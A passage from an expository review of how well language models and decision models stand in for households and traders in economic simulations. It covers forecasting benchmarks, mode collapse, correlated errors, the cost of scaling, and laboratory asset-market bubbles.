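The safe prediction seriously distorts a simulation, which needs the right number of people in each group. If 97 percent of the unemployed stay unemployed each month, 91 percent of them are still out of work after three months, compared with about 12 percent if half stay unemployed each month. The real share in the second case would be higher, because people who have been out of work longer find jobs more slowly. In the first case, a recession would last for years even if firms started hiring again. A modeller could instead ask for the probability of each outcome and have the program use those probabilities to draw one at random, as EconAgent does with willingness to work. In HouseholdBench, the models give only a single category, so its results can't be used to judge whether their probabilities would be any better.

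GPT-6 Astra relied most on the common answer. On five of the nine category tasks, it predicted the same outcome for every person.

### Training a small model on household records

Huang and colleagues also tried to improve two open models by fine-tuning them, that is, by training them further on examples of the task. They used about 100,000 records from the 18 ordinary tasks and left out all 14 policy tasks. They then took 16 predictions per record and averaged the amounts. The smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, has 4 billion parameters, few enough to run on a good personal computer. The relative errors on amounts were:

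| | Ordinary tasks | Policy and shock tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No-change baseline | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.14 | 1.43 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, fine-tuned, average of 16 | 0.87 | 1.13 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.96 | 1.04 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, fine-tuned, average of 16 | 0.87 | 1.03 |

Fine-tuning and averaging together cut the small model's error on ordinary tasks by 24 percent, to below Fable's. Fine-tuning alone reduced the error to 1.00, and averaging removed much of the remaining random variation between predictions. Averaging two predictions from Fable made almost no difference.

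The small model's error on policy tasks fell by about a fifth, which is consistent with Huang and colleagues' conclusion that the improvement carries over to these tasks. But at 1.13, the error was still larger than that from assuming households don't respond at all. Fine-tuning alone made the larger Qwen model worse on these tasks, raising its error from 1.04 to 1.18. Training on ordinary behaviour therefore produced an inexpensive and accurate forecaster of that behaviour, but a modeller with a policy question would do better to use Fable without extra training.

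### How many survey records a model is worth

The trees had a large supply of records, and many researchers have only a few hundred. Gao, Han and Liang (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, therefore propose measuring a language model by the amount of data it could replace. They train a statistical method on more and more records until it predicts as well as the language model. The number of records at that point is the model's equivalent sample size:

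N* = min{N : e(N) ≤ e(LLM)}

Here e(N) is the average error of the statistical method after training on N records, and e(LLM) is the error of the language model, which uses none of them. A large N* means the language model already contains a lot of information about the question.

Gao and colleagues applied the measure to GPT-4 using the 2021 wave of the Panel Study of Income Dynamics. Each prompt described a person's age, schooling, job, family, health, religion and other traits. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, needed at least 590 records to match GPT-4 at predicting home ownership, at least 41 for drinking and at least 17 for hourly wages. These are lower bounds at 95 percent confidence, and a simpler regression method gave somewhat higher ones. For smoking, the researchers couldn't rule out that a single record was enough to match GPT-4.

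GPT-4 was wrong about home ownership for 24 percent of people and about smoking for 23 percent. These error rates alone don't show that home ownership was harder to predict. Most American adults don't smoke, so a forecaster can do well by predicting that nobody does. Home ownership is much more evenly split, so GPT-4 had to use the details in the prompt.

The result for wages matters most for simulated economies, and it is discouraging. Even with a long description of each person, GPT-4 did only about as well as a formula fitted to 20 people's records. GPT-4 is now an old model, and the leading models in HouseholdBench would probably score higher. The measure also depends on the statistical method, since a better method would need fewer records to match GPT-4.

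Gao and colleagues also describe how to score predictions of a policy's effect, which the rebate tasks in HouseholdBench do not test. Nobody can observe the same household both with and without a payment. Suppose a government pays a randomly chosen half of all households. The researcher multiplies each recipient's spending by 2 and each non-recipient's by −2. The result is meaningless for any one household, but its average over similar households equals the effect of the payment. If recipients spend an average of $4,060 and the others $4,000, the average is half of $8,120 minus half of $8,000, or $60. The researcher can then compare how well a language model and a statistical method predict effects, as with wages. Gao and colleagues do not apply this method to data.

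### Following the average but missing the groups

Simulations of booms and recessions need households that change their behaviour as the economy changes. *Do LLM Agents Really Mimic Humans?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can reproduce these changes, using 24 rounds of the New York Fed's survey between 2016 and 2023. The researchers gave each respondent's profile to four models, along with recent figures for unemployment, inflation and interest rates, and a memory of the previous round. The models then predicted how the household expected its spending to change over the next year.

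Liu and colleagues used a rank correlation to compare each model's average prediction in each round with the average human answer. The correlation is 1 when both series put the rounds in the same order, and around zero when they are unrelated. It was 0.84 for GPT-5, 0.65 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.36 for GPT-3.5 and −0.12 for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Correlations were much lower when people were compared with LLM agents of the same age, education, housing or income. GPT-5's average correlation across income groups was −0.23, and no model exceeded 0.19 on any of the four characteristics. These figures are puzzling because the overall average is built up from the groups, and random noise in small groups should weaken a correlation of 0.84 without turning it negative. Still, they don't support the idea that a persona makes a model respond as that kind of person would. The models' answers also clustered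 far more tightly than people's, a problem known as mode collapse.

Leakage makes even the good averages hard to interpret, because a model may have seen the period's history in its training text. GPT-3.5's training text ended in September 2021, so Liu and colleagues could compare rounds before and after that cutoff. When they added the date to the prompt, GPT-3.5's correlation for the earlier rounds rose from 0.00 to 0.36, which suggests that the date helped it recall the period. For the later rounds, the correlation was about −0.4 with or without the date. But only about seven rounds fall after the cutoff, and with so few, a correlation must exceed about 0.79 in size to differ reliably from zero. Adding the date made no difference to GPT-5's overall result. Liu and colleagues concluded that they could hardly tell whether GPT-5 was reasoning about the economy or had absorbed the history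 of the period, and they chose GPT-3.5 for the rest of their work.

Their remedy is to give the model a line of economic reasoning that fits the person. Language models first draw a graph that links a change in the economy to an intermediate step, and that step to the household's decision. For example, higher interest rates might tighten household budgets, which in turn lowers spending. Each link has a direction and a strength between 0 and 1. A program searches Google Scholar for research on each link and removes any link the research doesn't support. The model also rates how much a person's characteristics strengthen or weaken each link, on a scale from −1 to 1.

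For a given person, the strength of a link is

w = s × (1 + δ₁) × (1 + δ₂)

where s is its basic strength and δ₁ and δ₂ are the ratings for the two characteristics that matter most. The strength of a whole path is the size of the economic change times the strengths of its two links. The program picks the strongest path, puts it into words, and adds it to the prompt.

Suppose a rise in interest rates has a size of 0.6, its link to tight budgets has a basic strength of 0.7, and the link from tight budgets to spending has a strength of 0.8. If low income has a rating of 0.5 on the first link and nothing else matters, that link's strength becomes 1.05 and the whole path's strength is 0.50. If high income has a rating of −0.6, the link's strength becomes 0.28 and the path's is 0.13. If a path through inflation has a strength of 0.20 for both people, the poorer person's prompt will describe how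 higher interest rates squeeze the budget, and the richer person's will describe inflation.

With this addition, GPT-3.5's overall correlation rose from 0.36 to 0.86, slightly above GPT-5's, and its correlations within groups rose to between about 0.24 and 0.39. The overall correlation fell to 0.58 without the intermediate steps, 0.55 without the personal ratings, and 0.51 when the program picked a random path instead of the strongest. The method may bring back some leakage, because more recent language models drew the graph and the papers that support it can include research on what households did after 2021.

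Liu and colleagues then put the improved agents into EconAgent and simulated April 2020 to December 2021, with the real unemployment, inflation and interest rates in the prompts. The correlation between simulated and real unemployment rose from −0.36 to 0.39. This is still a weak result, because real unemployment fell in almost every month, so copying the unemployment rate from the prompt would have tracked it much better. Unemployed agents in EconAgent have also chosen not to work, so better predictions of household spending can do little to make the simulated unemployment realistic.

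### What people believe about inflation

Beliefs about inflation affect how people save, borrow and bargain over pay, and central banks regularly survey these beliefs. British inflation rose to its highest level in decades just after GPT-3.5's training text ended. *Inflation attitudes of large language models* (Anesti, Hill and Joseph, 2026) used this timing to test the model on an event its training text could not have covered.

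In one study, GPT-3.5 received the profiles of the 4,472 people in the Bank of England's survey of February 2023. The prompt also listed recent price rises: 17 percent for food, 9.8 percent in restaurants and cafes, about 88 percent for energy and about 5 percent for everything else. The model chose among the survey's options for how much prices had risen over the past year. Its average answer was about 3 percent without the price information and 10.8 percent with it, compared with 8.6 percent among the real respondents and 9.2 percent in the official statistics.

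Raising the model's temperature brought the average down to 9.4 percent. Anesti and colleagues had picked this setting using the November 2022 survey, so the match in February was a fair test. But the match improved partly because some simulated people gave the nonsensical answer that prices had fallen, even though energy cost 88 percent more.

The model was much worse at predicting individual answers. The correlation between a person's own answer and the model's answer for that person was 0.03 at the low temperature and −0.01 at the high one. Some of this is expected, because the profiles don't include what people buy or read, and the researchers shuffled the answer options for each person. Across groups, the model's answers varied with income and housing in roughly the right way, but were clearly wrong for age. People aged 55 to 64 reported inflation about 5 percentage points higher than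 people aged 16 to 24 did, after adjusting for their other characteristics, while the model's answers were 0.4 points lower for the older group.

The model also predicted that high inflation would last longer than people expected. Its average forecast for inflation five years ahead was 5.4 percent, compared with 3.9 percent in the survey. Simulated workers with these forecasts would keep demanding large pay rises long after real workers had stopped.

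Some of GPT-3.5's errors resemble human ones. Shoppers notice food prices and give them too much weight. Food and restaurants make up 17 percent of the official basket, so 1 extra point of inflation there adds 0.17 points to the total. Past surveys suggest that it adds about 0.3 points to the inflation people perceive. It added 0.68 points to GPT-3.5's answers, so the model exaggerated a real human bias. The model also had quirks with no obvious human counterpart. Inflation in another 79 percent of the basket hardly affected its answers when that inflation was between zero and 2 percent, but above that it affected them almost exactly as much as it should.

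Using a newer model isn't an easy fix. Anesti and colleagues removed the price information and asked later GPT models the same question. The average answer rose by about 3 percentage points for each year later that a model was released, even among models with the same official training cutoff of September 2021. The researchers suspect that later rounds of training, which use people's ratings of the models' answers, exposed the models to news of the inflation. In a simulated economy with stable prices, agents based on such a model may answer from the start as if prices were rising fast.

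*Generating Inflation Expectations with Large Language Models* (Zarifhonarvar, 2025; published in the *Journal of Monetary Economics* in 2026) compared a range of models in simulated survey experiments. Expectations differed considerably between models, and agents running on proprietary models disagreed with one another less than those running on open ones. Some models predicted inflation above the actual rate, as American households do. Agents with lower incomes or less education expected higher inflation, as in human surveys. Agents changed their answers when given information, especially about where inflation was heading, but how much depended on the model. Zarifhonarvar proposes using such agents to test central bank announcements. Anesti and colleagues are more cautious, because the training text of the models in that study covers the period of the surveys, so memorization may explain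 some of the resemblance to human answers.

The same problem affects forecasts of inflation itself. *ChatMacro* (Alam, Boyle and colleagues, 2026) collected ChatGPT's forecasts of American inflation in real time, and they were mostly inaccurate and out of date. By contrast, when researchers tell a model to pretend it is at a past date, its forecasts are about as good as standard ones. Poor forecasts aren't in themselves a fault in agents meant to represent ordinary people, who also forecast badly. But a good match with past surveys isn't evidence that the agents will react realistically to the next shock.

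Better information about each person helps more reliably. In *Simulating Macroeconomic Expectations using LLM Agents*, Lin, Sun and Yan (2025) built simulated households from personal characteristics, earlier beliefs about the economy from real surveys, and posts on X. For simulated economic experts, they replaced the posts with professional backgrounds and web search results. They then repeated two published experiments, one on how people expect economic shocks to affect inflation and unemployment and one on house prices, and predicted answers to the Michigan survey in 2025.

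The agents' answers were more alike than people's, but closer to the human distribution than the answers of a language model given only a simple prompt. When Lin and colleagues removed one component at a time, they found that the earlier beliefs mattered most for matching the spread of human answers, while the other components mattered more for giving human-like reasons. This fits the HouseholdBench result that the best forecast of someone's stated probabilities is their previous answer.

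Errors can also build up in long simulations. In all these tests, the information about the household comes from a real interview. In a simulated economy, only the starting information does, and the model's own answers then become the household's history. Suppose a model predicts spending that is 1 percent too high each quarter and then treats its prediction as what the household spent. After five years, spending would be 22 percent too high, unless the household ran out of money first. HouseholdBench starts every prediction from the household's true record, so a model can do well on it and still accumulate errors in a simulation.

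## Can a simulated population be both varied and large?

A country has millions of households that behave differently. Most simulations use at most a thousand or so LLM agents, and usually one language model generates all their decisions. Modellers can add agents by using more computing time, but making the agents differ as much as people do is harder. Without those differences, modellers learn little more from a large population than from a small one.

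### Why the spread of behaviour matters

A group's total behavior can depend on how its members differ as well as on what the average member does. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed this in 1978 with a model of crowds that also applies to bank runs. Suppose each of 100 depositors will withdraw their money once a certain number of others have done so. The first waits for nobody, the second waits for one other person, the third waits for two, and so on up to 99. The first withdrawal sets off the second, which sets off the third, until all 100 have withdrawn. If every depositor instead waited for the average number, 49.5, nobody would withdraw because nobody would go first.

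Language models tend to lose this spread through mode collapse. For example, the models in HouseholdBench over-predicted the most common outcome. Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025) suggest in *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* that training on text teaches a model to favour likely answers. That can't be the whole explanation, because a model that predicted human text perfectly would give each answer as often as people do. Later training may matter more, since developers then reward models for good answers, and a model that has learned one good answer will tend to repeat it.

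### Errors that don't average out

Copies of one model also share its mistakes. Take an agent's error to be the difference between its choice and what the real household would have chosen. Let σ² be the variance of one agent's error, and let ρ be the correlation between any two agents' errors. The variance of the sum of N errors has N terms of σ², one for each agent, and N(N − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

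σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

Adding agents shrinks the independent part of the error in their average, but not the part they share. With 1,000 agents and independent errors, the variance of the average is 0.001 of one agent's variance. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, it is about 0.30. If the standard deviation of one agent's error is $400, the average of 1,000 independent agents is typically off by $13. The average of 1,000 correlated agents is typically off by $219, and so is the average of a million.

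The 0.3 is only an illustration, but shared errors do occur. In the Pokhara simulation, for example, changing the language model made the typical agent poorer. Real people's decisions are correlated too, because they hear the same news and pay the same prices. A simulation should reproduce that correlation without adding more that comes only from the language model.

Repeating a run with new random draws won't reveal a shared error, because every repeat uses the same model, so twenty runs can agree closely and all be wrong. Using several models helps if their errors are unrelated. With four such models, each deciding for a quarter of the agents, the 0.30 would fall to about 0.08. But models often make the same mistakes. In HouseholdBench, three leading models from two companies all predicted far more spending from a raise than people reported.

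### Models that return probabilities

One way to recover the spread is to ask for probabilities instead of a single answer. Decision models are a new kind of AI model that does this. Like LLMs, they read a description and a question in ordinary language, but they return a probability for each option on a fixed list instead of writing text. In November 2026, Saxena and colleagues compared ten decision models with eight LLMs on data from a spending survey, a set of economic games and a job-choice experiment. They focused mainly on the four decision models that score highest on a general benchmark: TypeSafe's Jev, Liquid's D1 Ultra, Baseten's Mammoth and a model from Perplexity.

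The survey questions came from the New York Fed, which asks households what they would do with 10 percent more income next year, and with 10 percent less. There are seven possible answers to each, such as saving all of the extra money or spending some and saving some. The models received the profiles of 1,000 respondents, including age, education, employment and income. Saxena and colleagues measured the fit with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect match:

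D = Σ pₖ log₂(pₖ/qₖ)

Here pₖ is the share of people who gave answer k, and qₖ is the share of the model's responses that gave it. If people split evenly between two answers and a model splits 90 to 10, the divergence is 0.74. The divergence is large when a model almost never gives an answer that many people give.

A uniform guess, which gives each of the seven answers an equal chance, scored 0.66. Seven of the nine LLM set-ups scored between 1.22 and 2.47, so they fitted the spread of human answers worse than the uniform guess did, and the personas did not prevent this. The other two set-ups, GLM Flash and Gemini 4 Argon, did better, at about 0.55, and the four leading decision models scored between about 0.24 and 0.43.

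The second measure tests whether a model gives typical answers. It is the chance that a randomly chosen answer from the model is more common among people than a randomly chosen human answer. Suppose 50 percent of people choose A, 30 percent choose B and 20 percent choose C. A model that always answers A scores 50 percent, while human answers compared with each other score only 31 percent. A model with no variety can therefore score higher than people do. On this measure, the leading decision models and the LLMs did about equally well in the spending survey.

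The job-choice data came from a field experiment by the economists Alexandre Mas and Amanda Pallais, in which applicants to a call centre chose between a job with standard office hours and one with a different arrangement, such as working from home. As the wage gap changed, the share of people choosing each job changed gradually, because some people value working from home more than others do. The LLMs mostly switched abruptly, nearly always choosing one job up to a certain gap and the other beyond it. A simulated labour market built on these answers would overreact to small changes in pay near that point and barely respond to changes elsewhere. The leading decision models produced smoother curves. The best was off by an average of $1.14 an hour across the five arrangements, compared with $1.55 for the best LLM.

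### What decision models get wrong

Decision models did less well in the economic games. People and models decided, for example, how much money to share with a stranger, or how many of 100 boxes to open when one hides a bomb that wipes out the winnings. Saxena and colleagues compared these ordered answers using the Wasserstein distance, the average distance the model's answers would have to move along the scale to match the human ones. The leading decision models were closer to the human distribution than the LLMs in 79 of 80 comparisons. But human answers were quite spread out, so a uniform guess did well too. Jev did worse than the uniform guess, and the best result beat the uniform guess by only 2.4 percent of the range of answers. The LLMs gave typical answers more often than the decision models in all 80 comparisons, by 5 to 29 percentage points.

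Neither kind of model reproduced careless choices. Mas and Pallais estimated that 25 to 30 percent of the applicants weren't paying attention and chose at random, but the rate was close to zero for nearly all the models. The comparison of job choices doesn't reflect this difference because the researchers removed inattention before fitting the curves. The data are older than the models, so leakage may have helped both kinds.

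A decision model can reproduce the spread of answers in a population without reproducing lasting differences between people, which is another limitation for simulations that run for many months. Suppose every household receives $100 a month for a year, and in any month half of them save it and half spend it. If the same people always save, half the households end the year with $1,200 and half with nothing. If the program instead draws each household's choice at random every month, about 85 percent end with between $400 and $800, and almost none end with nothing. Both populations match a one-time survey, but the second has hardly any of the hand-to-mouth households that spend most of a windfall.

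### Personas, human examples and traits

Modellers can also try to get more variety from an ordinary LLM. Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha tested how far background, instructions and examples help. Their agents sold items over 60 rounds in an auction where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Before each round, each agent set a reserve price, the lowest price it would accept. The researchers ran 40 agents on each of three models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all now old. They gave each agent the profile of a real participant.

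The standard deviation of reserve prices was 23 for people and about 8 to 12 for agents. Changing the temperature made little difference. A modeller who looked only at profits would miss this difference in spread, because agents earned between 33.0 and 34.5 per round and people earned 32.8. Telling agents to seek risk raised their prices but left them tightly clustered.

Human examples helped more. The researchers showed each agent the first 30 rounds of its human counterpart's decisions and told it to continue in the same way. The largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the agent's and the person's prices, which is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for no overlap, fell from 0.62 to 0.31. The variety of each agent's prices roughly doubled but remained well below the human level. The method needs a record of each person's earlier decisions, which a modeller may have for spending but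 not for choices under a new policy.

A cheaper approach is to describe each agent by a few numbers. In *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (Jackson, Manning and colleagues, 2026), a prompt gives the model a list of traits with a score for each, such as "Altruism: 2 out of 5". The list of scores is the agent's type vector. Three traits with five levels each give 125 possible types. The researchers compared GPT-4.1's choices with 119,147 decisions by 78,657 people in ten roles from classic economic games.

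GPT-4.1 mostly gave one or two answers in each game when it had no type vector, a set of scores for risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust. With these scores and the right mixture of types, it reproduced most of the spread in human choices. But Jackson and colleagues fitted the mixture for each game to the human choices in that game. This shows that GPT-4.1 can produce the range of human behaviour when a researcher already knows that range.

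Matching individuals is harder because one type has to fit a person's choices in several games. Among 1,734 people who had played at least five roles, a single trait cut the median error from 28.8 to 13.2 percent of the range of possible choices. For 448 of them, about a quarter, no type came within 10 percent. Some of the improvement comes simply from variation in the answers, which gives the researcher more choices to match. Even an irrelevant trait, such as fondness for the smell of old books, substantially improved the fit. Adding more irrelevant traits soon stopped helping, while economic traits continued to improve the fit up to about three.

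In the most useful test for simulations, Jackson and colleagues left out one game, chose each person's type from the other games, and used that type to predict the person's choice in the game left out. The error was 11 percent larger than that of a statistical model trained on other people's choices in the same game, while the error from using a randomly chosen human answer was 43 percent larger. These figures somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because they use whichever number of traits worked best for each game. Still, they suggest that a type can capture something lasting about a person, which independent monthly draws cannot. A modeller would need data to decide how many households of each type to include, and games played mostly in classrooms may be a poor guide to household budgets.

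### Agents that grow more alike

A population that starts out varied may not stay varied. Including an agent's whole history in every prompt is expensive, so many systems have the language model summarise it every few simulated months. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Systems with Prospect-State Propagation* (2026), Chen, Chen and Karray argue that this causes "action convergence", in which agents gradually come to behave alike. Each summary drops some personal details and keeps the news that everyone shares, such as the unemployment rate. A household with a normal wage but dangerous debts can then start to behave like its neighbours, even though such households may be the first sign of a financial crisis.

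To measure this, they calculate how similar each pair of agents is and convert the results into an effective number of different agents. If 100 agents form ten equal groups, and the agents in each group are identical but have nothing in common with those in other groups, the effective number is 10. When the agents used plain summaries, the effective number was 28.5 percent of the population in runs of 50 steps and 18.5 percent in runs of 200 steps. With periodic reflections, similar to EconAgent's, it was 42.5 percent in the shorter runs and 30.2 percent in the longer ones.

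Under plain summaries, the share also fell as the population grew, from 68 percent with 20 agents to 20 percent with 500, while the effective number rose from about 14 to 100. This drop in share is weaker evidence of convergence, because a newcomer is more likely to resemble someone already present in a larger group, and the same would be true of real people.

Their remedy gives each agent three numbers that the program updates at every step, without calling the language model. The numbers come from prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses. One records how much more the agent dislikes losses than it likes gains, and another how it distorts probabilities. The third is a reference point, the level of wealth that feels normal. In its simplest form, the rule for the reference point is

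new reference point = 0.1 × wealth + 0.9 × old reference point

If a household's wealth drops from $10,000 to $8,000 and stays there, its reference point falls to $9,800 after one step and takes about seven steps to fall halfway to $8,000. During that time, the household's prompt differs from that of a household that always had $8,000.

With 500 agents, this system kept the effective number at 56.5 percent of the population. But half of the diversity score measures differences in the three numbers, and the program adds a small random change to one of them at every step, so the score can rise without the agents' behavior becoming more varied. A better test is whether the economy's ups and downs look more realistic. On that measure, this system scored 85.3 percent, compared with 82.0 percent for SAMAS, an earlier system by two of the same researchers. This small gain comes partly from hand-written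 psychological rules, as with the mood score in EconAI.

Variety also matters in simulated financial markets, where traders who all agree have little reason to trade.

### What a million agents would cost

A full EconAgent run with 100 households takes 32,000 calls to the language model. A run with a million households would take 320 million calls, 240 million for decisions and 80 million for reflections. The original run cost $30 and took two hours. At the same rates, the larger run would cost $300,000 and take 20,000 hours, or more than two years. The months have to run in order, but the program can send calls for many households at once, so more computing capacity would shorten the run without changing the number of calls.

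Saxena and colleagues measured average prices and speeds that give more current estimates. An LLM can return EconAgent's work and spending numbers in one call. A decision model needs a separate call for each, and it can't write reflections.

| Model | Calls | Cost | Days, with 1,000 requests at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (LLM) | 320 million | $374,000 | 23 |
| GPT-6 Sol (LLM) | 320 million | $279,000 | 6.3 |
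| GPT-6 Luna (LLM) | 320 million | $16,000 | 7.9 |
| Jev (decision model) | 480 million | $10,600 | 1.3 |
| Perplexity (decision model) | 480 million | $2,900 | 1.8 |

These estimates are probably low, because EconAgent's prompts include earlier exchanges and its reflections are longer than the answers in these tests. They also cover only one run, and a policy comparison needs at least two. Decision models save a lot of time, but Jev is only slightly cheaper than Luna. Decision models also make coarser choices. Saxena and colleagues assume at most ten options per call, whereas EconAgent's households choose among 51 levels of spending.

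Simulating a million agents may not be worth the money if the goal is to estimate a national average, since errors the agents share soon matter more than the size of the population. A large population is more useful for studying rare groups. If one household in 1,000 is deep in debt, a population of 100 will probably contain none, while a population of a million will contain about 1,000. Size also matters when the simulation has to represent who meets or trades with whom.

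Some large simulations save money by calling the language model less often. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes OASIS, a social simulation that supports up to a million agents. Not all of them are active at once, and some of their actions don't involve the language model. In an economic simulation, households could keep their old spending plans in months when the program doesn't call the model for them, but they would then respond late to news such as a tax cut.

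### One answer for a whole group

Another way to reduce the number of model calls is to use the same answers for many similar people. In *On The Limits of Agency in Agent-based Models* (2025), Chopra, Kumar and colleagues simulated New York City's 8.4 million residents during the COVID-19 pandemic. They grouped residents into archetypes by characteristics such as age, sex and income. For each archetype, they asked GPT-3.5 several times whether such a person would go to work that week. They used the share of "yes" answers as a probability to draw a separate decision for each member. About 400 queries were enough for one weekly decision across the whole city, or one for every 21,000 people.

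A test with 300 queries per step compared this method with 300 individual LLM agents, scaled up to represent the city, and with 8.4 million agents that followed fixed rules. After being fitted to past data, each version forecast later unemployment. The mean squared error was 25 for archetypes, 41 for fixed rules and 57 for the individual LLM agents. Infection forecasts ranked in the same order. This supports using archetypes when the number of queries is fixed, especially for a disease that spreads through contacts between people. It doesn't show that archetypes would beat 8.4 million individual LLM agents, which would be too expensive to run.

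Drawing each member's decision separately from the group's probability keeps the members from all doing the same thing, but any error in that probability affects the whole group. In the study of who went to work, the researchers asked about each archetype three times, so the estimated probability could only be 0, one third, two thirds or 1. If GPT-3.5 outputs "yes" half the time, all three answers will match in a quarter of cases, and then either everyone in the group works or nobody does. Chopra and colleagues found that asking more times significantly improved GPT-3.5's results.

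Archetypes also leave out personal histories. Two people in the same group receive the same probability even if one has just lost their savings, unless savings are part of the group's definition. Adding characteristics to the definition soon removes the advantage of grouping, because six characteristics with ten levels each produce a million possible groups. Independent draws also make lasting differences within a group average out over time, as in the savings example above.

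### Twelve million separate decisions

A small decision model can make a separate choice for every household, even in a population of millions. Li, Wang and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong (*S2-MAS*, 2026) created 500 million synthetic personas from survey data and ran a simulation with 12 million of them. Their model, YN-mini, has 421 million parameters, roughly a tenth as many as the smaller Qwen model in HouseholdBench. They built it by training Laya, an open decision model, on 2.93 million examples from household surveys. Laya needed the training because it had done little better than random guessing when Saxena and colleagues tested it.

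Each household considered two purchases separately, one costing 20,000 yuan and the other 30,000, each with a matching credit limit. For each purchase, it could postpone, borrow half the price or borrow all of it. YN-mini made these 24 million choices in just under four hours on 14 graphics processors, including the time for the accounts. At that speed, the 480 million choices in a million-household version of EconAgent would take a little over three days.

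The system reaches this size by leaving out most of the economy. Each household makes one choice per purchase price, and a separate program then uses fixed rules to calculate its cash and debt for the next 12 months. Purchases don't affect prices, jobs or other households, so the run is more like a very large survey than a simulated economy.

The 12 million households are also less varied than their number suggests. Raising the price and the credit limit increased average consumption by 9,162 yuan among households headed by people aged 25 to 34. All 2,364,307 households headed by people aged 65 or over postponed both purchases. The older households could all make the same choice if the program always takes the most probable option, as it does in another experiment in the same paper. If each older household had a 10 percent chance of buying, random draws would produce about 236,000 buyers,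 while always taking the most probable option would produce none. Li, Wang and colleagues advise checking this age pattern against real purchases before using it to forecast demand.

YN-mini correctly predicted 74.6 percent of responses from people whose answers were not in its training data. A baseline that always chose the most common answer to each question was right 71.8 percent of the time, and every other model in the full test did worse than this baseline. But a model can achieve high accuracy by favoring common answers. On macro-F1, which gives rare answers equal weight, YN-mini scored 0.38 and the baseline 0.32, and several models with much lower accuracy scored about as well as YN-mini.

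The language of the prompt strongly affected every household at once. In a smaller test based on 207 survey records, the researchers raised the purchase price and credit limit by 50%. Average consumption rose by 17,148 yuan when the prompts were in English and by 1,194 yuan when they were in Chinese, although the model and the households' finances were the same.

A separate test with real spending data shows that a model can predict individuals fairly well and still get the total wrong. Li, Wang and colleagues used a larger, 9-billion-parameter model to predict the annual spending of 1,060 Chinese households around a 2018 tax cut. Its average error per household was 3.4 percent smaller than that of a model in which households optimise, and 2.1 percent smaller than that of a no-change forecast. But it predicted average spending of 79,746 yuan, when the actual average was 99,301. The forecast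 was too low for every income and wealth group, so the errors didn't cancel out.

The model simulated decisions only for the last four months of the year, and the forecast used earlier spending to fill in the first eight. To reach the real total, the households would have had to spend 49,696 yuan in those four months, but the model had them spend 30,141, which is 39 percent less. Its response to the tax cut was even less plausible. The cut gave the average household an extra 221 yuan by December, but the model reduced spending by 904 yuan. Running the same model for 12 million households would reduce the sampling error in that estimate but would not correct the model's implausible response.

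## Do language-model traders produce the bubbles that human traders do?

Surveys test LLM agents one at a time, while a financial market also tests how they react to one another, because each trader's orders change the price that the others see. In 1988, Vernon Smith, Gerry Suchanek and Arlington Williams ran small laboratory stock markets and showed that even people who knew what a share would pay could bid its price far above its value, and that the price then crashed. Researchers have since run similar experiments with language models in place of people.

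### A share worth 14

In *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025), each trader starts with 100 units of cash and 4 shares. The market lasts 30 rounds. In each round, every share pays a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability, and cash earns 5 percent interest. After the last round, the experimenters buy back every share for 14.

These rules fix the share's fundamental value, which is what its payments are worth to someone who never resells it. In the last round, a share brings an average dividend of 0.70 and then 14 from the buyback, or 14.70 in total. A trader who keeps 14 in cash also ends up with 14.70, so the share is worth exactly 14. One round earlier, the share brings 0.70 and is then worth 14, so the same calculation applies, and so on back to the first round. The short version is

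fundamental value = average dividend / interest rate = 0.70 / 0.05 = 14

A trader who pays 20 for a share in the last round ends up with an average of 14.70 instead of 21. Earlier in the game, paying 20 can make sense for someone who expects to sell the share for 22 in the next round, because 22 plus the dividend is more than 21. If enough traders think this way, they create a bubble in which the price can keep rising for many rounds, and whoever holds the shares at the end loses money.

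Traders submit orders, such as "buy 2 shares at 15 or less", and the program picks the price at which the most shares change hands. Suppose buyers bid for 2 shares at 16, 3 at 15 and 4 at 13, while sellers offer 1 share at 13, 4 at 15 and 3 at 17. At 15, buyers want 5 shares and sellers offer 5, so 5 change hands. Only 1 would change hands at 13 and 2 at 16, so the program sets the price at 15.

For comparison, Henning and colleagues ran 19 markets with people, a mixture of Caltech students and staff and online participants. The average human price was about 21 units away from the share's value of 14, measured as the square root of the average squared error. A typical human market priced the share at more than twice its value for much of the game.

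### Prices near the fundamental value

Henning and colleagues then ran three markets with each of six language models, using 20 copies of the same model as traders. The typical distance from 14 was 0.7 units for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.9 for GPT-4o, 1.8 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2.4 for Mistral Large, 4.2 for Grok-2 and 5.1 for GPT-3.5. Even the largest of these distances was about a quarter of the human one.

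In the Grok-2 markets, the price rose and then crashed, as it often does in human markets. With GPT-3.5, it rose steadily and never crashed, which is rare with human traders. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, it fell well below 14 before recovering. No human market dipped that far, and the dip makes little sense because any trader could have profited by buying.

The LLM agents also used less varied strategies than people and finished with more similar wealth. In another three markets, Henning and colleagues mixed four copies of each of the six models. The models' average final wealth ranged from 669 to 690 units, close to the 674 or so expected for a trader who never bought or sold anything, so no model gained much at the others' expense. Prices stayed near 14 in two of these markets, and the third had a bubble with a lower peak than in human markets.

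Henning and colleagues concluded that researchers shouldn't use language models in place of people in such experiments, or even to try out a design before running it with people.

### The same share, with larger bubbles

In *Dissecting AI Trading* (April 2026), Ouyang and Sui tested 14 models in almost the same market and reported a different result. The starting cash and shares, dividends, interest rate, buyback price and auction were the same, but the game lasted 20 rounds instead of 30. The average price across all their markets rose above 14 in the early rounds and later fell back, and trading was heaviest around the peak.

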